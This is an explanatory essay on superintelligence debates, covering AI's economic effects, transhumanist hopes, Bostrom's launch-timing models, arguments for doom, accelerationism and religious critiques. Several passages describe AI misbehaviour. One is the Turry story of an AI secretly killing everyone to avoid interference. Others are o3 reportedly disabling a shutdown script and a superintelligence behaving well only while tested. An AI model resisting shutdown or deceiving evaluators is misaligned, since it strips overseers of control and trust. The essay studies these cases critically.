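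Short-term forecasts differ widely even among economists who don't expect an explosion. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53%, because many tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Jones and Tonetti cite a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who changed some of his assumptions and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

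### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products and adapt to them. Better AI directly speeds up only some of this work, because hospitals and airlines have to show that a new system is safe, workers have to learn to use it, and companies have to reorganise.

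Electric power took several decades to transform factories. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Firms may need to make similar changes to benefit fully from AI. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to attend meetings and wait for colleagues to review it.

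This account is convincing for AI as a tool that people learn to use, but less so for an AI that can do a whole job, because a company could employ such an AI much as it employs a remote worker, without redesigning everything first. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will replace people so completely, and expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising it.

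### Evidence from 2026

Mathematics needs almost no laboratories or permits, so greater intelligence should have a large effect there sooner than in most fields. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which OpenAI published in October 2026. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the claim in the paper. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports OpenAI's warning that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

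The evidence from biology is harder to interpret. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026) reports that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have made a useful contribution, but the case doesn't show that AI can make such discoveries without years of human laboratory work.

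AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has predicted more than 200 million structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments would have taken about 80 years to produce what it did in one. But the number of new drugs approved in the United States has mostly stayed near 50 a year since AlphaFold's release in 2021. Most drugs that began with its help would still be in development, so this doesn't show that it is useless for medicine.

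Greater intelligence should affect software sooner, because companies can release software without building a factory or running a clinical trial. But the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% and releases by only 30%, without a corresponding increase in downloads (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

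If coding became 2.8 times as fast but releases only 1.3 times as frequent, Amdahl's law implies that coding was about 36% of the work behind each release. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by only about 56%, unless AI also sped up testing, design and decisions about what to build. This is only a rough illustration, because more coding activity doesn't necessarily mean faster coding. The lack of extra downloads suggests another limit, which is the time people have to try new software.

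Firms are adopting AI steadily but not explosively. The share of US firms using it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures discussed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and by the economist Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment* (August 2026). At that pace, AI would reach half of all firms in nearly five more years, though adoption may speed up as AI improves.

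McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) finds that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms that report any effect on their operating profit has stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern. Enthusiasts can reply that these firms are still using AI to help people with parts of their jobs, whereas the case for explosive growth is about AI and robots that can do nearly all the work.

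## What enthusiasts hope for, and why some of them are afraid

Transhumanists wanted to end ageing and improve the brain long before computers could translate a sentence. Superintelligence matters more to them than any one drug or implant because they expect it to do the research for all their aims at once. Others accept nearly the same argument but conclude that superintelligence will probably kill everyone.

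### What transhumanists want

The philosopher Max More gave the word "transhumanism" its modern meaning in a 1990 essay. In a 1999 letter to Mother Nature, he thanked her for her work so far and announced seven amendments to the human constitution. The first would end "the tyranny of aging and death". Others would sharpen the senses, enlarge memory and intelligence, and give people more control over their emotions. In the last, he declares that humans will not remain purely biological.

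Bostrom, More and others drafted the Transhumanist Declaration in 1998. Its 2009 version says that people may overcome ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to Earth. It also warns that new technologies could destroy most or all of what people value, so this fear has long been part of the movement's programme.

According to Urban's account on Wait But Why, Kurzweil expects tiny robots in the bloodstream to repair or replace worn-out cells, and artificial additions to the brain to let people think billions of times faster. People would replace one part after another until nothing biological remained. Other transhumanists hope for uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a program. An uploaded mind could keep backup copies, though philosophers dispute whether a copy would be the same person or only someone with the same memories.

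The hope of abundance rests largely on nanotechnology, which means building things molecule by molecule. If machines could place atoms cheaply, an object's cost would depend on how complex its structure was rather than how rare its materials were. Urban suggests that a diamond might then be cheaper than a pencil eraser.

Researchers could pursue each of these aims separately, but success in one would often achieve little without the others. Curing every cancer, for example, would add only about three years to average life expectancy in rich countries, because most of the people saved would be old and soon die of something else. A superintelligence could work on all the causes of death at once. Wait But Why quotes Bostrom as saying it is hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence couldn't solve or at least help to solve. His examples include disease, poverty, ageing and the limits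 of human intellect and emotion.

Max More relied less on a single event. In a 2002 exchange with Kurzweil, he preferred to speak of a "surge" of progress rather than a singularity.

### A year of life for every year lived

Kurzweil expects the first benefits before 2045. In interviews in 2024, he said that medical progress was adding about four months to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year they lived, and that by around 2029 it would add a full year, at least for people who look after their health. Enthusiasts call this point "longevity escape velocity". For over a century, life expectancy at birth in the longest-lived countries rose by about three months a year, so progress would have to be roughly four times as fast. The slow clinical trials described in the previous section make 2029 look very early.

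Even if he is right, gaining a year of life expectancy each year would not make people immortal. A 65-year-old who did so would keep a 65-year-old's risk of dying. In rich countries that risk is roughly 1% a year, and at that constant rate half of a group of 65-year-olds would be dead after about 70 years. For 85-year-olds, the yearly risk is nearer 9%, and half would be dead in a little over seven years. The very old need treatments that make them biologically younger, and they need them soon. This is one reason the date of superintelligence can seem so urgent to someone who hopes to live to see it.

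### Wanting the cures without the rest

Many AGI enthusiasts mainly want cures and wealth. In his essay on a "country of geniuses", Amodei avoids discussing uploaded minds and space travel because he thinks they make good futures sound like science fiction.

This difference affects how much a person needs superintelligence. Someone who wants to become a digital mind may see no other way to do it in time. Someone who wants cures might get them from specialised AI, such as a better AlphaFold, or from ordinary research. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) illustrates how medical progress without AGI would weaken the case for haste. Suppose we became confident that, without AGI, the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting nine and a half years does now, because the risk per year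 would be a tenth as high for the last 45 years. Most people alive today could wait for much safer AI and still expect to see it.

### How the stakes turn a guess into a priority

Enthusiasts can make superintelligence their top priority without being sure it is coming. Even a modest chance of an event that would affect everything a person cares about can matter more than a near certainty of something smaller.

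Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, took this reasoning about as far as it can go. He estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, if a civilisation used all its stars:

- The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars.
- Advanced technology might get 10⁴² calculations per second from the resources of each star.
- A human mind needs about 10¹⁷ calculations per second or less.
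- All the stars together could therefore run about 10³⁸ minds at once.

If each simulated life lasts a century, every century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. A more cautious estimate, which assumes only biological humans with ten billion around each star, still puts the loss at more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

Bostrom concludes from these numbers that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than making progress quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what is available, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses only 1% of it. A utilitarian who counts future lives should therefore accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. He sums this up as "Minimize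 existential risk!", where an existential risk is one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects.

The conclusion assumes that future lives would be worth living, that their value adds up without limit, and that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to a death. Many people reject the last assumption. Others accept all three but distrust the method, because it can rank any project with the slightest chance of affecting the far future above feeding people who are hungry now. In a later paper, Bostrom calculated that if the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom recalls in *Full speed ahead!* that in 2016 he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking this claim literally, although he shares Bostrom's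 concern for future generations.

### What a year's delay costs people now alive

Bostrom also considered the person-affecting view, which holds that we have obligations only to people who exist now or who will exist regardless of what we do. On this view, the people alive now also have to survive until humanity reaches a wonderful future, so speed matters and has to be balanced against safety.

Urban felt this conflict too. Near the end of his Wait But Why essay, he wants everyone to be extremely careful for the sake of all future humans, until he thinks about "not dying". He then notes that the millions of future people aren't hoping for anything, because they don't exist.

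About 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Let d be this yearly share, p the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and p′ the chance after a year of further safety work. If success would give every survivor the same enormously long life, the delay is worthwhile when:

(1 − d)(1 − p′) > 1 − p

If the risk today is 20%, a year's delay has to reduce it to about 19.4%. The required cut is 0.75 percentage points multiplied by the chance of success after the delay, so it gets smaller as the risk rises. At a risk of 90%, a cut of less than 0.08 points is enough.

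This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Every survivor receives the benefits, including the poor and the very old.
- A failed launch kills everyone.
- Life after a successful launch is so long or so good that the ordinary years before it hardly matter.
- People who don't yet exist count for nothing.
- Waiting brings no new danger, and the safety work actually happens.

The fourth assumption has by far the largest effect. *Astronomical Waste* implies that a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by one part in a billion. Under the person-affecting standard, the reduction must be several million times as large. Two people who agree about every technical question can therefore disagree completely about whether to slow down.

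### Bostrom's case for launching fairly soon

Bostrom develops the person-affecting side in detail in his 2026 paper. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette, in which anyone who declines to play is safe. He writes, "If nobody builds it, everyone dies", in answer to the title of a recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

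In his simplest model, people now have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If a launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%, so the 97% figure depends on radical life extension, not on better medicine in general.

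Averaging can make such a gamble look acceptable even at a 96% risk that everybody dies, because a small chance of living 1,400 years makes up for it. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He therefore tries a version in which additional years gradually lose value, using a rate from health economics. In the simplest model, that rate lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. The small change may reflect the choice of rate more than human preferences, since researchers measured the rate in choices about ordinary lifespans.

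His second model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year. It gives the delay that maximises average life expectancy:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the starting risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

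The model sets m₀ at 2.5%, because people with a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death live another 40 years on average. But real people's risk isn't constant, and because most of the world's population is young, only about 0.75% die each year now. The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50% with both death rates.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay if 2.5% die each year | Best delay if 0.75% die each year |
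|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | none |
| 1% | none | 26 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |

The longest delays in the last column are too long, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older. Even so, the constant 2.5% clearly makes the model undervalue waiting over the next decade or two. The general pattern still holds after the correction: waiting is pointless if safety progress is very slow, a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast, and the best delay is longest when progress is somewhere in between.

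*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier paper, reached a similar but less extreme conclusion, finding that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk, so giving them better safety methods might simply lead them to launch earlier.

Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and get its help. He therefore recommends moving quickly until AGI is available and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on whether safety research would speed up as he expects, and on whether anyone could pause. He notes that the leading company is probably only a few months ahead of its rivals, which leaves little time for a pause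 unless the companies agree to one.

People may also learn less than they hope from testing the finished system. In his model, a system with a 20% risk passes a test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time. After five passes in a row, the odds that the system is the safer one have less than doubled. A superintelligence that recognised a test could behave well until it was over, which would make the results even less informative.

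Pausing AI development has dangers of its own. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of having AI at a given level from the danger of advancing to the next one. A pause stops only the second, so another month of waiting is worthwhile when the research done in it reduces later danger by more than the month adds. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to secret or military projects, and if chips kept improving, AI might advance very suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary halt could also become permanent.

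### Replies to Bostrom

Haggstrom calls this accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. He complains that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work did more than almost anyone's to draw attention to them. But Bostrom had already written in 2003 that a person-affecting view favours speed. In the forum version of the paper, he tells readers not to fixate on the numbers and says other important factors would affect the best date. Haggstrom thinks such caveats are too convenient, because politicians may act on the result and ignore them.

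His objection about preferences is harder to answer. He argues that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. They also care about their descendants and humanity's survival, which a count of their own years leaves out. A model meant to serve the interests of existing people should use their real preferences, and nobody has measured those well for choices this strange.

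Haggstrom also asks for consent. He accepts that unanimous agreement is impossible, but wants a solid majority of the world's population to approve before anyone builds superintelligence. An elderly or dying person could answer that nobody asked for their consent to a delay either. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and that giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier date. People who want to wait and people who want an early launch can't both get their way, because a single launch would affect everyone. A vote would at least make the decision public, instead of leaving it to a few companies.

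### From the same premises to extinction

In the second half of his Wait But Why essay, Urban describes humanity as walking along a balance beam, with extinction on one side and "species immortality" on the other. 99.9% of all species have gone extinct, and none has reached immortality. He thinks superintelligence will probably push us off one side or the other. He cites a 2013 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which AI experts, on average, gave human-level AI a 52% chance of turning out well or extremely well, a 31% chance of turning out badly or extremely badly, and a 17% chance of being roughly neutral.

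A civilisation has a real chance of species immortality only if it keeps reducing its risk of extinction quickly enough. Even a small risk will end it sooner or later if that risk stays the same every century. If the risk were 1% in the first century and halved every century after that, the total chance of extinction would be only about 2%. Superintelligence might make this possible by defending against every other threat, but only if it is not a threat itself.

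The argument for fearing superintelligence uses the same premises as the hopeful case, especially the claim that intelligence gives power, and adds two claims about goals.

Bostrom argues that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. A very intelligent machine could therefore understand human morality perfectly but not aim to follow it, much as a historian can understand a religion without believing in it.

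Second, some steps are useful for very different goals. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Whether a machine's goal is to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi, it will usually do better if it has more computers, money and energy, and if nobody switches it off or changes its goal. It could therefore resist shutdown without fearing death or hating people.

Urban illustrates this with Turry, an AI that a small company builds to practise writing "We love our customers" by hand. Turry becomes superintelligent, secretly kills everyone to prevent interference, and turns the Earth into paper, pens and copies of itself. Its goal never changes, but it is harmless while it is weak. The story also shows why a machine's good behaviour before it gains power may be poor evidence of what it will do afterwards.

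These two claims don't establish that extinction is likely. The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones training will produce. The pressure to gain resources is strongest in a machine with an open-ended goal and long-term plans. A machine whose only goal is to write one good note would gain almost nothing from extra resources, so even a mild preference for obeying the law could outweigh that gain.

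Urban also assumes that a machine's motivation is whatever its programmers gave it. This was a natural assumption in 2015, but developers don't write a final goal into today's language models. They train the models on human text and then reward behaviour they like. This makes his example of an AI that ends hunger by killing everyone less convincing, because these models usually understand what people mean. But it also means developers can't look up which goals the training produced.

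Experiments partly support this worry. In 2025, the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test and found that much of this behaviour came from confusion about which instruction took priority. When they made clear that the shutdown came first, the models complied. An AI can therefore resist shutdown to finish an ordinary task, as the theory predicts, but this case doesn't show a persistent drive to survive.

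Kurzweil responds to this danger by arguing that AI will be part of our bodies and brains, so it "will reflect our values because it will be us". That would work only if people merged with AI before it became superintelligent. So far, AI has advanced in data centres while brain implants remain experimental, so a superintelligence could arrive well before people could merge with it.

Amodei gives a different answer in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his early 2026 essay on the risks. As Haggstrom quotes him, he thinks people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat theories about its behaviour turn out to be wrong. Haggstrom replies that Amodei should explain exactly where the theory fails and why the failure would favour humanity. Complexity makes confident forecasts of both doom and safety harder to defend. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also doubt that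 we can rely on alignment, the effort to give AI human values, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with ours.

### Two changes of mind

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In autobiographical notes from 1998, which Barrat describes in his book *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and compared people to lemmings.

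In 2000, Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right and do it. He gave up this belief over the next few years, as he describes in essays from 2008. He concluded that intelligence helps a mind achieve its goals but doesn't correct them, so somebody would have to get the goals right in advance.

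One of his proposals was "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. This would avoid making today's morality permanent, but it assumes that people's improved wishes would agree, and nobody knows how to build such an AI.

Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that disaster is almost certain if superintelligence is built with anything like present methods. Bostrom reports that they want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They still seem to want superintelligence after a very long delay, and suggest that genetically enhanced geniuses could help make it safe. They have kept much of the transhumanist hope and changed their minds mainly about how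 to achieve it.

Their policy doesn't depend on counting future generations. If the risk is 99%, then by the earlier inequality a year's delay benefits people now alive even if it reduces the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The dispute with Bostrom is therefore partly about ethics and partly about how dangerous a launch would be. The argument persuaded Good and Yudkowsky, who had once hoped for the opposite, but their change of mind doesn't establish how high the risk is.

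### Accelerationists and the calls to slow down

Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. A movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, formed online in 2022 around the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under a pseudonym. Its founders describe the growth of intelligence as a continuation of the physical processes that produced life, and some of them don't mind if humans are not the final stage. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen makes the more familiar argument that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and he calls the deaths that faster AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

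Andreessen is right that if AI were certain to end disease, tens of millions of people would die for each year it was delayed. But he leaves out the risk that AI causes a catastrophe, and a delay that reduced this risk even slightly could save as many lives. Cutting the risk of killing eight billion people by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, which is more than the number of people who die in a year.

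In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, publicly asked for a slower pace of AI development. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reported that month that Anthropic had committed to the first step on its own, that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to match it, and that Elon Musk had written "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

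People who had worked in the laboratories gave stronger warnings. According to NDTV, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, before his shares in the company had vested, and warned that AI could kill all humans. The timing makes his warning hard to dismiss as a sales pitch. In October, KSAT reported, current and recently departed laboratory staff spoke about the risks at a New York City Council hearing.

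These proposals differ greatly in strength. Inspectors inside a company don't by themselves delay anything, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the work. Amodei's second and third steps lie in between, and they depend on cooperation from rivals who fear that someone else will go ahead.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium. In its model, a government compares the advantage of getting ahead with the damage it would suffer if anyone lost control of a superintelligence. Above a certain level of risk, pausing is the better choice whatever the government thinks of its rival's interests. The paper uses a 15% chance of catastrophe, partly because surveys of more than 2,700 researchers found that between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Such surveys record opinions and don't measure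 the danger. A government that believed the risk was 1% could accept the model and keep racing.

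## How the idea spread, and what critics say explains its appeal

Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson and More take different sides in these disputes, but in the 1990s they all wrote to the same email list. Its members discussed self-improving AI when few AI researchers took it seriously. Some people they influenced later founded or funded the companies now trying to build it.

### From a mailing list to the companies

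The list belonged to the Extropians, a transhumanist group that More helped start. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, growth in order, intelligence and vitality. They wrote to one another about uploading, nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Globaia, which adapted a critical paper on the movement into a guide for general readers, dates the Extropy Institute from 1988 to 2006 and counts Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the Extropians of the 1990s.

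Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute took the idea to a wealthier audience. The institute held conferences called Singularity Summits between 2006 and 2012, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, both spoke at the 2010 summit. That year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, who supported the institute and became one of DeepMind's first backers. Google bought the company in 2014.

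Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the same year. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman praised the book on his blog in early 2015. That May he told Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The two men and several others announced OpenAI in December. Altman later wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai", although Yudkowsky had spent years warning about what such a company might build.

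These links show that the idea influenced the founders, but it wasn't the only cause. In 2012, neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins, and large technology companies wanted the researchers who could build them. Without that success, the founders would have found it much harder to raise money.

### The readers of Urban's essay

Urban published the first half of his essay on 22 January 2015, and people had shared it about 22,000 times on social media by the time the second half came out a few days later. A reader on Product Hunt counted 23,532 words in the two halves, about an hour and a half of reading, and made a shorter version because the essay had turned his view of the future "inside out".

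Specialists recommended it too. Guan (2015) called it "a perfect primer for the layperson" in *Wait But Why*, a notice for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the two posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's book. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has recorded the first part of Urban's essay for its series of course readings. *The Path to Superintelligent AI* (2025), a summary of the essay written ten years later, still recommends reading the original.

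The essay's influence on people who build AI is harder to establish. Knowledge at Wharton counts Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the blog's fans. The investor Joe Lonsdale, in *Tim Urban on Superintelligence, Mars, Fermi Paradox*, says that Urban's predictions shaped the way many builders thought about the future. But Lonsdale is a friend of Urban's, was introducing him on a podcast, and names no builder who changed course. The influence of Bostrom's book on OpenAI is better documented.

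### Superintelligence as a company goal

By 2025, the heads of large companies were using language that Urban had expected his readers to find absurd. Amadori and colleagues quote Altman's January 2025 essay *Reflections*, where he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim at superintelligence "in the true sense of the word". They also quote the founders of Safe Superintelligence, a company with "one goal and one product".

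In June 2025, Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, which uses the vocabulary of the intelligence explosion but describes a much less shocking change. He wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Vinge had used "singularity" for a point beyond which nobody could foresee human life, but Altman expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He thought each advance would briefly seem impressive and then ordinary.

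Zuckerberg changed the meaning further in a letter that July. He wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. It would help people reach their own goals, create things and be better friends. An excellent assistant could do all of this without meeting Bostrom's definition, which requires being far ahead of humans in practically every field. So readers can't tell from the word alone whether a company is predicting the kind of machine Bostrom described or advertising a product.

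Governments have also adopted the word. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The accord shows how respectable the term has become, but it is poor evidence that the signatories accept the argument behind it, because a company could sensibly adopt all these measures for the AI it already has.

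### Why the essay persuades

Urban is good at explaining large numbers with familiar objects. In a podcast for the start-up investor Y Combinator (2018), he imagined 100,000 years of human history as a 500-page book, with two centuries to a page. Hunter-gatherers fill the first 450 pages, and everything from the steam locomotive to the smartphone fits on the last one. The image is accurate and easy to remember, but it covers only the past and doesn't show how the next page will differ.

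His staircase of intelligence is more misleading. Seeing an ant, a chimpanzee and a human on successive steps makes it seem natural that there are more steps above. The drawing depends on the assumption that intelligence is one quantity with plenty of room at the top, which Chollet and Kelly dispute. When the blogger Jason Kottke recommended the essay in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (2015), he quoted a passage with a similar image, in which an AI leaps from village idiot to Einstein and beyond.

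Urban also explains readers' disbelief before they can object, attributing it to straight-line thinking, limited experience and "something called cognitive biases". Muehlhauser comments that the last phrase is about as informative as "due to something called psychology", since there are dozens of such biases. Urban's explanation may also lead readers to dismiss sound doubts as errors in their own thinking.

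Urban says he expected critics to call Kurzweil's hopes impossible, but found them agreeing that superintelligence could achieve all of them if people made it safe. Muehlhauser, who shares that view, points out that the critic Urban cites is Bostrom, another futurist. Bostrom and Kurzweil do disagree, but both already accepted most of the argument. Muehlhauser suspects that most AI scientists would have said that "obviously that stuff can't happen".

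Urban's most memorable passages replace a range of estimates with a single story, such as the 90-minute leap to superintelligence. In the survey he uses, the median expert gave only a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years, and a 75% chance that it would within thirty. Urban reports these figures in his second half, but few readers will remember them as well as the story. His median date for AGI, 2040, combines several groups, including many people who weren't AI scientists. Muehlhauser notes that the most-cited AI researchers gave 2050.

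Some of the supporting details were wrong. Urban wrote that scientists had recently emulated a flatworm's brain, and used this to suggest that an ant and then a mouse might follow. Muehlhauser replied, "No we haven't." Urban also gave 2030 as an optimistic estimate for reverse-engineering the human brain, but Muehlhauser suspected that practically no neuroscientist expected to do it by then.

These errors don't all favour the hopeful side. Urban described the people who worry about AI as nervous and tense. According to Muehlhauser, many of them were 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would cause human extinction, while one researcher who was more hopeful put the chance of a really good outcome at about 65%. Muehlhauser generally agreed with the posts and thought most of Urban's case survived his corrections. The essay persuades partly because its main argument is serious, and its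 simplifications make that argument feel more certain than it is.

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls invoking AI that builds better AI a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand", because it excuses people from explaining how anyone would build so capable a machine. This was a fair complaint about Urban in 2015, who could only say that a future AI would work it out. It is weaker now that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, and Newport's remark that coding models struggle with anything beyond basic demonstrations is out of date. His complaint still applies to the question of how a model gets from writing code to directing research.

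### Salvation and apocalypse

Many critics think the appeal of superintelligence has little to do with evidence. Their oldest explanation is that belief in superintelligence is a religion for people who don't believe in God. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made this case in a 2008 article, *Apocalyptic AI*. He compared the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both he found people who felt trapped in a corrupt world and a mortal body, and who expected a new world in which they would have perfected bodies. Kurzweil and Moravec expected uploaded minds to live on in machines.

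Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, develops the comparison in an essay for the Social Science Research Council and divides it into six stages:

| Stage | In religious accounts | In accounts of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fallen world | People are deeply discontented with the present | Bodies and minds are imperfect |
| Prophecy | Someone warns of a coming event | AI will free people from their bodies |
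| Tribulation | War, famine and disaster | Lost jobs and social upheaval |
| Existential risk | Good and evil meet in a final conflict | Superintelligence doesn't share human values |
| Intervention | A divine figure saves humanity | A researcher solves the alignment problem |
| Utopia | A kingdom of peace | Abundance, life on other planets and digital minds |

The likeness is real, especially in Kurzweil's case, but no single believer accepts every part of the story. Altman's gentle singularity has hardly any tribulation. Yudkowsky expects the present path to end in extinction, with nobody saved. Thelot writes that the cataclysm is necessary for paradise to arrive, but most people who fear a cataclysm want to prevent it.

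The pattern is also too general to separate false alarms from true ones. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last moment. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for the Earth, their warning would fit nearly every stage of the pattern, and governments should still listen to it. So the resemblance between AI warnings and older prophecies doesn't show that the warnings matter less for policy, though Thelot claims it does.

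Thelot also cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. The list would look much the same however dangerous the world was, because everyone who can read it has survived all the dates on it. It does show how easily people become certain about a date, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure about 2029 or 2045, but a weaker reason to reject the view that superintelligence is possible.

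The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave the best-known version of the charge that belief in the singularity is a religion in a talk in Zagreb, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He called the belief "Religion 2.0" and "a clever hack", since committed atheists can have a god by planning to build one. He said it also comes with urgency, a chance to save the world and requests for money. He counted four routes to immortality: tiny machines could keep the body young, a scan could move the mind into a computer, an AI could reconstruct the dead from records and other people's memories, or, if we already live in a simulation, whoever runs it may have kept backups. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) revived the talk.

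Cegłowski says you can judge a strange claim from the inside, by examining the arguments, or from the outside, by looking at the people who make them. If visitors in robes told you that a UFO was coming and you couldn't refute them, you would still be wise to stay at home. This is sensible advice for anyone who knows that clever people can talk them into things, but what you conclude from the outside depends on which group you compare the believers to. The physicists who worried about a nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s were also a small, intense group with an alarming theory, and they turned out to be right.

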